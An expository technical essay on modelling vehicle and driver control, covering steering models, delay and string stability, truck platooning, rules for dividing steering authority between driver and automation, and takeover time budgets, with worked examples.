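The model ignores the car's mass and the sliding of its tyres, so it fails when the driver corners hard. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) puts the limit at a sideways acceleration of 0.5·μ·g, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This limit comes from comparing the model with a much more detailed simulated vehicle in curves. On dry asphalt, with μ = 0.9, the limit is 4.4 metres per second squared, and the one-degree turn is just within it. On packed snow, with μ = 0.3, the limit falls to 1.5, and a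 real car would run wide of the predicted path.

Dynamic bicycle models add mass and tyre forces. They also have limits, but researchers disagree about them. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one study that accepts a common version up to 0.4 g of sideways acceleration and another that accepts it only up to 0.2 g. Dynamic models still predicted measured positions better than simpler models in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026), with errors smaller by a factor of two to six in most scenarios.

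The choice of model could change the verdict after a crash. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a driver could have swerved three metres sideways in 1.5 seconds to miss a stationary lorry. She would have needed a sideways acceleration of at least 5.3 metres per second squared, first one way and then the other. That exceeds the kinematic model's limit even on a dry road, and beyond this limit the model predicts a tighter curve than a real car can follow. An investigator who used it would overestimate her chance of missing the lorry and might blame her for not trying.

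### The driver

Most modern models of human steering descend from the two-point model that Dario Salvucci and Rob Gray published in 2004. The driver looks at a near point, which shows whether the car is in the middle of the lane, and a far point, which shows where the road is going. *Generalized two-point visual control model of human steering for accurate state estimation* (2024) places them 6.2 metres and 10 to 20 metres ahead of the car. The driver turns the wheel at the rate

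dδ/dt = k₁·dθ_far/dt + k₂·dθ_near/dt + k₃·θ_near.

θ_far and θ_near are the angles between the car's heading and the two points, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are numbers that differ between drivers. The first two terms make the driver steer when either point moves across her view. The third makes her keep turning the wheel until the near point is straight ahead.

If a car is parallel to a straight lane but 0.4 metres off centre, the near point is 3.7 degrees to one side and a far point 20 metres ahead is 1.1 degrees to one side, so the near point is a much better guide to the car's position in the lane. In a bend the far point moves first, which gives the driver time to prepare.

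Drivers also take time to see, decide and move. *Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicle Control using the Two-Point Visual Driver Control Model* (2019) represents this with one delay for processing what the driver sees and another for the response of nerves and muscles in the arms.

Like the lane-keeping controller in the first section, the two-point model takes the middle of the lane as a given goal. In this model, a driver who moves half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room would appear to be making an error.

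### What delay does to control

In the 1960s, Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that people adapt to the vehicle or aircraft they are steering, in such a way that person and machine together often behave like one very simple system. For a car that is y metres from the middle of the lane, this system is

dy/dt = −K·y(t − τ).

The car moves back towards the middle at a speed proportional to its offset τ seconds ago. The gain K measures how strongly the driver corrects, and τ is her total delay.

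To find how much delay is tolerable, suppose the car weaves steadily from side to side, so that y = sin(ωt). The left side of the equation is then ω·cos(ωt), and the right side is −K·sin(ωt − ωτ). The two are equal if ωτ = π/2 and K = ω, so steady weaving occurs when K·τ = π/2, or about 1.57. The weaving dies out if K·τ is smaller than this and grows if it is larger.

An attentive driver with a delay of 0.3 seconds can use any gain up to about 5.2 per second, but a delay of 2 seconds lowers that limit to about 0.8 per second.

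The lane-keeping controller in the first section had a gain of 0.5 per second (25 metres per second times 0.02). Suppose a driver steers with the same gain but a delay of 2 seconds, and a gust pushes the car 0.4 metres to the right. She starts to correct after two seconds, moving the car left at 0.2 metres per second. The car reaches the middle of the lane four seconds after the gust, but she is still responding to its offset two seconds earlier, so it goes 0.2 metres too far left before it turns back. If she doubles the gain to correct faster, the car goes 0.6 metres too far left, then more than 0.8 metres too far right, and eventually leaves the lane.

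A driver with a long delay can stay stable by correcting gently, but gentle corrections are of little use in an emergency. The equation applies to someone who is late with every correction, such as a remote operator with a slow video link or a driver who keeps glancing at a phone. A driver who has just taken over from the automation instead loses a few seconds once and then, if all goes well, drives with her ordinary delay.

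### Controllability

Control theory has a precise test of whether an input can control a system. A system is controllable through the driver's channel if some sequence of inputs p could take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman showed around 1960 that, for a linear system with n state variables, this is true exactly when the matrix

[P, A·P, A²·P, …, Aⁿ⁻¹·P]

has rank n, which means that its columns together can reach every combination of state variables.

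In a model whose state is only a car's offset and angle to the lane, v is the constant speed and L is the distance between the axles. Steering changes the angle but not, at first, the offset, so P = (0, v/L). Once the car has turned, it starts to move sideways, so A·P = (v²/L, 0). The columns P and A·P point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the driver can bring the car to any offset and angle. If v = 0, both columns are zero and the test fails, because steering does not move a stationary car. The test also fails if the modeller adds the speed of the van in front to the state, because the driver has no input that changes it.

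Passing this test shows very little about human control, because it establishes that a suitable input exists but not that anyone would provide it. The test depends on A and P, whereas attention affects p, so a driver asleep with her hands near the wheel passes. When driver and motor turn the same steering column, P equals M, and the test gives the same result for both, whatever either can perceive or understand.

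The test also puts no limit on the size or speed of the input. In the earlier example of the stationary lorry, the driver's car remained controllable in Kalman's sense until impact, because a strong enough brake would have stopped it in any distance. A passenger in a driverless taxi fails the test because she has no pedals or wheel and P is zero, even though the taxi may track her reasons well.

Car safety engineers use "controllability" in another sense. In the industry standard ISO 26262, it concerns whether the people at risk could avoid harm by reacting correctly and in time. This sense is closer to what matters, but assessments have generally assumed that the driver is part of the control loop and aware of the situation, and automation puts both assumptions in doubt.

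*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes its theory as "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". Operational control theory is still useful for ruling out remedies that cannot work. If a remedy relies on the driver steering away from a hazard, and the delay equation shows that she cannot, her moral awareness will not help.

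### The core components

The state equation can include anything that moves the car, but it doesn't specify what to include. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) breaks the system into core components, mainly of the vehicle and the driver, so that manufacturers and licensing authorities can follow the chain of control from one component to the next and find where a person has lost control. *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) adapts the list of components for city streets, then uses it to model a car overtaking a cyclist. The right-hand column of the table shows where each group of components would enter the state equation.

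| Category | Core components | Place in the state equation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Stress, distraction and other states; perception; decisions, including goals, reasons and moral understanding | The delay and gain behind p; no term for reasons |
| Vehicle | Sensors, data from other vehicles and the road, pedals and wheel, automated driving system | A, P and M, and the program that computes m |
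| Infrastructure | Road geometry, junction layout, road sensors, traffic lights | The path the car should follow, and part of w |
| Environment | Weather and other outside conditions | Friction, which changes A and P, and wind, which is part of w |

Calvert and Mecacci treat the environment as "regular", with no rain or wind to affect traffic, and assume that the engine and transmission work. These simplifications are sensible for a first model, but they remove some of the conditions in which automation is most likely to hand control back to a person.

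Calvert and Mecacci count the driving system as the controller of a fully automated car. In a partly automated car, they count the interaction between the system and the driver as the controller. "Controller" is an engineering term here and does not imply responsibility, since an interaction cannot be held responsible for a crash.

The list is more useful as a checklist than as the start of a complete equation. A developer can use it to ask who designed each component and who would notice if it failed, but many of the connections between components have no known mathematical form. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that describing just one variable, how society's values affect the level of danger people accept, would be a massive undertaking.

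### What automation leaves the driver to do

The driver is the component that changes most as automation increases. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this change by counting the behaviours that each SAE level requires of a person.

A driver's behaviour can be sorted into the three kinds that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983. Skill-based behaviour is automatic, like steering along a familiar road. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, such as giving way at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

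The baseline was a European driver who had just passed the test. Heikoop and colleagues found 128 skills in a working group's list of what driving tests should assess, and 254 rules in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. No list of knowledge-based behaviours existed, so they assembled 65 behaviours, such as handling a skid and predicting what other drivers will do, from documents about advanced driving courses. At each level, they then removed the behaviours that the automation takes over and added new ones, such as supervising the system and understanding how it divides tasks with the driver.

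| Behaviours required | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 | 0–40 | 0–39 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 | 29–51 | 0–29 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 | 0 or unknown | 0 |

Level 2 removes only 14 of the 128 skills that drivers use by habit and adds 16 knowledge-based behaviours, which gives them a quarter more to work out. Heikoop and colleagues also note that the lower levels of automation take over tasks people already do well, such as accelerating and braking, and leave them the harder ones.

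The ranges at Level 3 are wide because the skills a driver needs depend heavily on the operational design domain. A driver whose system works only in traffic jams needs nearly all the skills of a Level 2 driver, while one whose system works almost everywhere needs 43, many of them for preparations such as checking the tyres. But a Level 3 driver must take over on request, and she then needs the skills of a manual driver again. If she has not practised them for months, she may have to reason through something she used to do automatically. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that relying on the driver as a fallback at this level is misplaced, and that designers or control-room operators may be better candidates for responsibility.

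The conclusion is plausible, but the counts do not prove it. They give checking the oil the same weight as emergency braking, and they cover the tasks a driver has to do without measuring how well she does them. The claim that unused skills decay comes from other research. Nobody had tested the framework on drivers, and Heikoop and colleagues describe the figures for Levels 4 and 5 as largely speculative. The rise at Level 2 is more convincing than the exact numbers because a driver at that level, by definition, supervises the machine and so has to understand it as well as the road.

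### Vehicles in a line

When several vehicles follow one another, each of them is part of the traffic that the next one has to respond to. In a platoon, a line of vehicles drives close together under linked automatic control. Lorries save fuel this way because the air resistance is lower. The usual rule for the gap, as Ploeg and de Haan give it in *Cooperative Automated Driving*, is

d = r + h·v,

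where d is the desired distance to the vehicle in front, r is the distance at a standstill, v is the follower's speed and h is the time gap. At 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second, with r = 3 metres, a time gap of 2 seconds means a distance of 47 metres. A time gap of 0.3 seconds means less than 10.

A platoon must be string stable, which means that disturbances do not grow as they pass down the line. If the first lorry brakes lightly and each follower brakes a little harder than the one in front, the last may have to make an emergency stop.

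Human drivers cannot use such short gaps because they respond with a delay. A follower who keeps to the rule accelerates at the difference between the leader's speed and her own, divided by h. If she responds after a delay τ, her speed obeys the same kind of equation as the weaving car, with gain K = 1/h. She can follow one vehicle stably only if τ/h is below π/2, so h must be more than 0.64·τ.

String stability is more demanding. If the leader's speed rises and falls regularly with frequency ω, the follower's speed varies by the leader's variation multiplied by

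1/√(1 + h²ω² − 2hω·sin ωτ).

This factor never exceeds 1 if hω is at least 2·sin ωτ at every frequency, which requires h to be at least 2τ. A driver with a delay of one second therefore needs a gap of at least two seconds. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, she could follow a single lorry stably, but in a line of such drivers, a variation that repeats about every seven seconds grows by up to 19% per vehicle and can more than double by the fifth follower. Real drivers can do better by watching the traffic several vehicles ahead. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, a driver with a one-second delay could not follow even one vehicle stably.

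Radio makes the short gaps possible. In the system that Ploeg and de Haan describe, each vehicle transmits its intended acceleration or braking to the one behind, whose own sensors cannot measure it. The time gap can then be as short as 0.24 seconds without loss of string stability. If the radio link fails, the follower switches smoothly to ordinary adaptive cruise control and increases its distance. If the follower's own sensors fail, it makes an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision, because it could not detect an unequipped car that had cut in by radio alone.

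None of these fallbacks depends on a quick reaction from a driver, which is good engineering. But string stability describes only how speed and distance vary along the line of vehicles, so a string-stable platoon can still go to the wrong destination.

### Who controls a platoon

When a lorry joins a platoon, its state equation changes because the leader's braking and acceleration now determine part of the follower's automatic input m. The leading driver can therefore slow down a lorry she cannot see. When the follower leaves the platoon, this link ends and the follower's own driver regains full control. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) examined how these changes affect each person involved in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*.

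The leading driver has the clearest role. She steers or supervises her own lorry and can end the platooning at any time, but she may also have to monitor the whole platoon, and she needs to understand the system well enough to do so. In the simpler form of platooning, a following driver still steers while the system controls the distance to the lorry ahead. In more automated forms, he only monitors or does nothing. In either case, the lorry ahead blocks most of his view. People outside the platoon also influence it. A planner at the haulage company chooses the route, a road authority decides where platoons may drive, and a traffic centre can close a lane.

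If the automation disengages, the driver of a following lorry may be too slow to help. Calvert and colleagues report a simulator experiment by Zhang and others in which 22 professional lorry drivers took control of a platooning lorry. Drivers who had been monitoring took 2 to 3 seconds on average, and those who had not been monitoring took more than 5. Even after taking control, drivers needed more than 10 seconds to become fully engaged in driving.

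Two hypothetical cases show what can go wrong. In the first, three lorries approach roadworks that close their lane. The leading driver expects the system to change lane by itself, realises late that it will not, and swerves into the open lane. His mistake is odd, because the case description also puts him in charge of the steering. The second lorry cannot safely copy the swerve, so its system prompts the driver to take over. He has been monitoring as instructed, but the roadworks are 30 metres away and he is travelling at 20 metres per second, which leaves him 1.5 seconds to react. He crashes into the roadworks, and the third lorry follows.

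Someone or something had operational control at every moment, but Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody had meaningful control when the system issued its request. The leader had misunderstood the system, the followers could not react in time, and the designers had not built it for this situation. The lack of control existed well before the crash but had not yet become apparent.

Their argument is less convincing than their conclusion. They say the platoon still generally responded to the main human reasons, so the failure was mostly one of tracing. But both following drivers had a strong reason to avoid the roadworks, and neither lorry responded to it, which looks like a failure of tracking. They also excuse the designers too easily. An engineer who builds a lorry that cannot copy a sharp swerve and gives its driver 1.5 seconds to react is well placed to foresee the result. If she also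 understood that others could hold her responsible, the crash would trace to her.

The second case concerns the route. Five highly automated lorries are driving to a seaport. The leader hears of road closures and takes an earlier exit than planned. Some of the following drivers notice, grab the wheel and continue to the planned exit. The others don't notice and end up stranded in a suburb with the leader. The operations manager blames everyone who arrived late, arguing that they could all have steered.

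The manager is right in Kalman's sense, because all the following lorries were equally controllable through the steering wheel. But they responded only to their drivers' most proximal reason, the intention to turn the wheel, and not to the plan to reach the port by the agreed route. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues discuss an earlier version of the case in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018). They say that even the drivers who reached the port were lucky rather than in meaningful control, because their lorries would have taken them to the suburb too if they had been looking away for a few seconds.

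As a remedy, the 2018 paper suggests that a lorry should follow the leader only as long as the leader's reasons are compatible with those of its own driver. Under this rule, the other lorries would have stayed on the motorway automatically when the leader left the planned route. The added automation would therefore increase the meaningful control that the drivers of the following lorries have.

This would work only if the software had the right reason to compare. If the leader had been right about the closures, a lorry programmed to keep to the planned exit would have left the platoon and driven into a dead end, even though its driver cared about the exit only as a way to reach the port on time. To respond to the driver's reason, the software would have to estimate the arrival time on both routes and follow the leader if the leader's route was faster.

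## Dividing steering authority between driver and automation

If a driver and a motor push the same steering wheel equally hard in opposite directions, the car goes straight, even if no one intended that. Engineers therefore need a rule for which input prevails. They have proposed several, and the choice among them may determine whether the car crashes in an emergency.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

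In a driving lesson, the learner and the instructor divide control, ability, authority and responsibility, which usually belong to one driver. The learner has control, because her steering determines where the car goes. The instructor has greater ability, meaning the skill, time and information to choose and carry out the right action. He also has more authority, since she steers only with his permission. If she scrapes a parked car, he bears much of the responsibility.

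A driver's authority has two levels, the authority to steer and the authority to decide who steers. Designers of automated cars have to settle both. For example, they may let the driver switch the automation on and off at any time, but let the automation take over from the driver only for emergency braking.

One party can have control while another has responsibility, as Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues point out in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*. This happens at Level 2. Such arrangements must satisfy ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility, so no party's responsibility may exceed its authority or ability. Because a machine cannot be held responsible, the automation's share of responsibility falls to the people who develop and approve it. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch,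 Baltzer and colleagues relate meaningful human control to ability, authority, control and responsibility, as well as to autonomy and accountability.

### Blending the two inputs

The most direct rule takes a weighted average of the driver's steering command and the automation's:

u = a·u_driver + (1 − a)·u_automation.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the driver's authority. If a = 1, she drives manually, and if a = 0, her steering has no effect. Dividing authority this way suits a car in which a computer reads the steering wheel and a motor turns the front wheels.

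Suppose a box lies in the middle lane of a motorway, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car cannot stop in that distance, but the lanes on both sides are empty. The driver turns the steering wheel 10 degrees to the left, and the automation commands 10 degrees to the right. In the kinematic bicycle model, each degree at the steering wheel moves the car about 0.33 metres sideways by the time it reaches the box. (This assumes axles 2.8 metres apart and front wheels that turn one degree for every 15 at the steering wheel and respond instantly.) Either command alone would move the car 3.3 metres sideways, more than the 1.9 metres needed to miss the box.

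With equal authority, the two commands cancel and the car hits the box. If the driver's share of authority, a, is 0.7, the result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 degrees to the left. This moves the car only 1.3 metres, so it still hits the box. The car passes the box on the driver's side only if a is at least about 0.8, and on the automation's side only if a is at most about 0.2. Any value in between causes a crash that either the driver or the automation would have avoided alone. Averaging works well when the two follow slightly different lines through the same gap, but poorly when they steer for different gaps.

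### Setting the driver's weight

The weight a can depend on whether the two inputs agree, as in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles*. The software multiplies the driver's steering input by the automation's and adds up the products over a short period. If both steer the same way, the sum is positive and the automation takes a larger share, which relieves the driver. If they steer in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the driver's input dominates. With the box ahead, the product is 10 × (−10), so the driver's input dominates and the car passes on the left.

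This rule favours the driver in every disagreement, even when she has missed something. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) cites work by Muslim and Itoh on a driver who begins to overtake without noticing an oncoming vehicle in her blind spot that the automation has detected. The rule would give her most of the authority when she was about to crash.

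In *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a better test, based on whether the driver's action would avoid the collision. They estimate a number V for the car's position and motion, which is negative if some sequence of steering and braking can still avoid the obstacle and positive if none can. Q is the same estimate if the driver's present action comes first and the best possible driving follows. The ratio Q/V, kept between 0 and 1, measures what they call the driver's insight. If V is −10, a driver whose steering leaves Q at −7 has an insight of 0.7, while one who has barely reacted and has a Q of −3 has an insight of 0.3.

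The automation's weight is then

1 − a = (1 − s₁)·(1 − s₂),

where s₁ rises from 0 to 1 with the driver's insight and s₂ rises in the same way with her "collision avoidance ability". A fixed minimum keeps the automation's weight from falling to zero. If s₂ is 0.5, a driver with s₁ = 0.9 leaves the automation a weight of 0.05, and one with s₁ = 0.1 leaves it 0.45. In the example of the box, the driver's swerve to the left would work, so she would score high on insight and keep nearly all the authority.

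The other factor, called "ability", depends only on V, which describes how much room the situation leaves for escape. The name is misleading because a racing driver and a learner in the same position get the same score.

Zhao and colleagues estimated V and Q from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, then trained the automation with simulated drivers and compared it with two other learning methods. When the simulated driver's insight was 0.3, the car avoided the obstacle in 93.4% of trials with their method, against 83.7% and 89.2% with the others. At an insight of 0.7, all three methods succeeded every time, but the new method's steering differed less from the driver's, by 17.9% on average against 24.1% and 26.3%. At an insight of 0.3, the difference was about 75%, similar to that of the other methods.

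They also tested a real car at 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h), with an obstacle that appeared 15 metres ahead. The car avoided it with a smaller detour than it made under a comparison method. In a harsher test with two drivers, the car avoided every collision under the new method but scraped the obstacle once under the comparison method. Two drivers are too few to estimate how often either method would fail on the road. The simulated success rates are more informative, but they depend on how well a model based on four people represents everyone else.

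The driver's mental state can also determine how much help she gets. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, model a driver who switches at random between finding the task easy and finding it hard. The software estimates which state she is in and adjusts its own acceleration and braking to suit. It adds its input to hers instead of averaging the two:

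u = u_driver + u_automation.

The driver's input always counts in full, but the automation could cancel it with an equal and opposite input, so the driver is not guaranteed any authority. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a second controller that also penalises the automation's effort. In simulations based on recorded lane changes, it intervened less and gave a more comfortable ride than their first controller, but traffic was moderately less stable and efficient.

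### Haptic shared control

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply torque to the same steering wheel at the same time. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) made an early case for it in *Haptic shared control*, noting that design guidelines commonly call for the human to be in continuous contact with the automation and to keep final authority. When the automation steers differently from the driver, she feels the motor push against her hands before the car has moved far.

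Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, model both parties as springs attached to the wheel. The driver's arms pull it towards the angle she intends, θ_D, with a torque of K_D·(θ_D − θ), where θ is the wheel's actual angle and K_D is the stiffness of her arms. The motor pulls towards its own target, θ_A, with stiffness K_A. If the torque from the road is negligible, the wheel comes to rest where the two pulls balance:

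θ = (K_D·θ_D + K_A·θ_A) / (K_D + K_A).

This is the blending rule with a = K_D/(K_D + K_A), except that the driver can now change a by tensing her arms, while the designer controls only K_A.

If the driver and the automation are equally stiff when the car is in front of the box, the wheel stays at zero and neither prevails. If the driver is four times as stiff as the automation, the wheel settles 6 degrees to the left and the car just misses the box. If the automation is four times as stiff as the driver, it prevails and the car passes on the right.

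The automation's stiffness also determines how hard the driver must push. To hold the wheel at 6 degrees to the left, she has to keep it 16 degrees (0.28 radians) from the automation's target. This takes 0.84 newton metres if the stiffness K_A is 3 newton metres per radian, 3.4 if it is 12 and 8.4 if it is 30. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) capped the guidance at 5 newton metres so that a driver could always overrule it, although the steering system could supply 70. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, 5 newton metres is about the torque produced by a 2.7-kilogram weight hanging from the side of the rim. Most adults could overcome that if they realised in time that they had to.

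Conflict between driver and automation can make steering less accurate, but does not always. In the simulations in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, the car strayed at most 0.25 metres from its path when driver and automation agreed. In one type of conflict, with a tense driver, it strayed 0.64 metres. In another type, the car stayed closest to its path, but steering forces were higher. Anyone who measured only the car's position would have rated that conflict as the best cooperation.

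Several designs make the automation less stiff when the driver resists. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, compared each party's torque with the car's sideways movement to detect conflicting intentions, then weakened the lane-keeping assistance. Drivers could change lanes smoothly, and the assistance still improved lane keeping. Izadi and colleagues found in simulation that two opposing commands of fixed stiffness kept the wheel near zero, whereas the driver could steer when the automation reduced its stiffness. Their automation also had to maintain a minimum torque for a safe manoeuvre, and raising this minimum increased its resistance to the driver.

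*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) describes automation that yields when the driver's arms are stiff enough to steer well. The paper's simulation took the driver's intention and stiffness as known, but software in a real car would have to estimate stiffness, perhaps from how hard the driver grips the wheel. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether the driver is right, because a driver who freezes in panic also has stiff arms.

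### Traded control

Under traded control, only one party has authority at any moment, so the designer has to choose when authority switches between driver and automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared traded with haptic shared control in a driving simulator. For traded control, it used the driver's torque to trigger the switch. If the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres, the automation's authority drops to zero. Once the driver's torque has stayed below this threshold for more than a second, the automation's torque gradually builds up again.

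The threshold is a push of about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. A driver trying to steer around a box will exceed it, so she gets her full 10 degrees and the car passes on the left. If her hand is only resting on the wheel, the automation gets its full 10 degrees and the car passes on the right.

| Rule | Setting | Steering wheel | Car's sideways movement | Who prevails |
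|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | a = 0.5 | 0° | None | Neither, and the car hits the box |
| Blending | a = 0.7 | 4° left | 1.3 m | Neither, and the car hits the box |
| Blending | a = 0.8 | 6° left | 2.0 m | Driver |
| Haptic shared control | Equal stiffness | 0° | None | Neither, and the car hits the box |
| Haptic shared control | Driver four times as stiff | 6° left | 2.0 m | Driver |
| Haptic shared control | Automation four times as stiff | 6° right | 2.0 m | Automation |
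| Traded control | Driver's torque above 0.2 N·m | 10° left | 3.3 m | Driver |
| Traded control | Driver's torque below 0.2 N·m | 10° right | 3.3 m | Automation |

Traded control does best here because both plans are safe and only a compromise between them is dangerous. It would do worse if the driver or the automation had a bad plan, because nothing would moderate that plan.

The changeover can also be dangerous. Suppose the driver starts to turn and then relaxes her grip, expecting the automation to finish the manoeuvre. The automation does nothing for one second, and the car covers 30 of the 40 metres to the box with nobody steering. A shorter delay would shrink this gap, but authority would then transfer more often. Wu and colleagues name frequent transfer as the main drawback of switching, since it can worsen both the driver's experience and the car's performance. A higher threshold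 would prevent accidental overrides but make deliberate ones harder.

### Driver and automation as players in a game

A fixed formula for a ignores the fact that each party may adjust its steering to the other's. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) traces a line of research, going back to 2011, that treats the two as players in a game. Each player has a cost function, a number that it tries to make as small as possible. For the car approaching the box, let θ = u_driver + u_automation be the angle of the steering wheel in degrees, with left as positive, and let the costs be

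- J_driver = (θ − 10)² + u_driver²
- J_automation = (θ + 10)² + u_automation².

The first term in each is the distance from the player's preferred angle, and the second is effort.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own cost by changing only its own input. Here, the equilibrium occurs when the driver contributes 10 degrees to the left and the automation contributes 10 degrees to the right. The wheel stays at zero, and each player has a cost of 200. If neither steered, the car would go just as straight and each would have a cost of only 100. But neither can lower its cost by stopping alone, because the other would then turn the wheel its own way.

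In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by committing first, and the other responds. If the driver leads, she can predict that the automation's best response to any input u_driver is −(u_driver + 10)/2. Her cost is lowest when she contributes 6 degrees, to which the automation responds with −8, so the wheel ends up 2 degrees to the right. Her cost is 180 instead of 200, but only because she saves effort by giving in a little. Moving first can therefore leave a driver further from the angle she wants.

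Changing the automation's goal helps her much more. If its cost is (θ − 10)² + u_automation², it also aims for 10 degrees to the left. The leading driver then contributes 2 degrees and the automation adds 4. The wheel turns 6 degrees to the left, the car misses the box, and her cost falls to 20. Wu and colleagues describe a recent lane-change model of this kind, in which the driver leads and the automation supports her intended path. They also describe a model based on a Nash equilibrium that shifts authority between the two as the risk changes.

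These calculations assume that each player knows the other's objectives and optimises perfectly. Zhao and Zhu (2024) relax the second assumption in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*. The driver in their model makes decisions only at some moments and is more likely to choose better actions, but does not always choose the best one.

*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) models a driver who minimizes a cost function combining tracking error and effort. The model suggests that a driver with no authority will do nothing, because her steering takes effort but cannot reduce the error. A driver who wrongly believes she has no authority would do the same. In either case, the automation may later return control to someone who has stopped preparing to use it.

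### The takeover time budget

The time budget is the time between a Level 3 system's takeover request and the moment when the car would reach the hazard, or the edge of its operational design domain, at its present speed. If the hazard is d metres away and the car is travelling at v metres per second, the driver can cope only if

d/v ≥ takeover time + manoeuvre time.

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The driver then still needs time to complete the manoeuvre. The time budget left after the takeover time is the takeover buffer.

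*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on control transitions. The largest analysis it cites found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers without a distracting task took longer in dense traffic (3.52 seconds) than in light traffic (2.58 seconds). Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, so results from simulators may not carry over to real cars.

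Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget that suits the average driver leaves the slowest ones in danger. A very long budget also has drawbacks, because drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm.

Researchers have suggested fixed time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the suggested budgets and found an average buffer of 6 seconds. That average is probably too low, because in eight of the eleven studies they list, the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one tested.

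In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the same three researchers tested 57 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task, then requested a takeover 7 seconds (194 metres) before a crash site. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three of task difficulty. Nobody crashed. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds braked and steered more gently than those with short buffers, and felt safer.

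The calm manoeuvres seen with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds do not show that giving people a longer buffer would improve their driving. Every driver had 7 seconds in total, so a buffer of that length means only that the driver took over within 1 to 2 seconds. The manoeuvres may have been calm because the drivers were quick and the situations easy, and the experiment could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

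The drivers also said how much time they would have liked. The answers fitted the line

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

Someone who takes over in 2.72 seconds would therefore like about 8.5 seconds, and someone who needs 6 seconds would like 11.3. To provide that time at 100 km/h, the car would have to detect the problem 236 metres ahead for the first driver and 314 metres for the second. A car whose sensors cannot detect problems that far ahead has to drive more slowly or be able to stop without the driver's help.

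Liang and colleagues turned the preferences into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. Its average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But the rule gives a driver predicted to need 3 seconds more time (9.35 seconds) than a slower driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds (8.40 seconds). The straight line avoids this problem, although it too describes groups of drivers better than individuals, because Liang and colleagues fitted it to group medians.

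### Authority that a driver cannot use

The guideline that humans should keep final authority suggests an argument about meaningful control:

1. Control is more meaningful if the car responds better to the driver's reasons.
2. More authority makes the car respond better to her inputs.
3. Her inputs express her reasons.
4. So more authority makes control more meaningful.

The third premise is often false. Suppose a driver swerves out to overtake, into the path of a vehicle in her blind spot. If she has full steering authority, the car responds perfectly to her proximal reason, which is to overtake, but does not respond to her more distal reason, which is to arrive alive. If the steering motor resists her, she has less authority, but the car is more responsive to what she cares about.

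The premise is especially doubtful just after a takeover. Authority can pass to the driver instantly, but her ability returns more slowly. The lorry drivers, for example, needed over 10 seconds to become fully engaged in driving. Carmakers commonly check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and her eyes are on the road. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found both to be only weakly related to a safe takeover.

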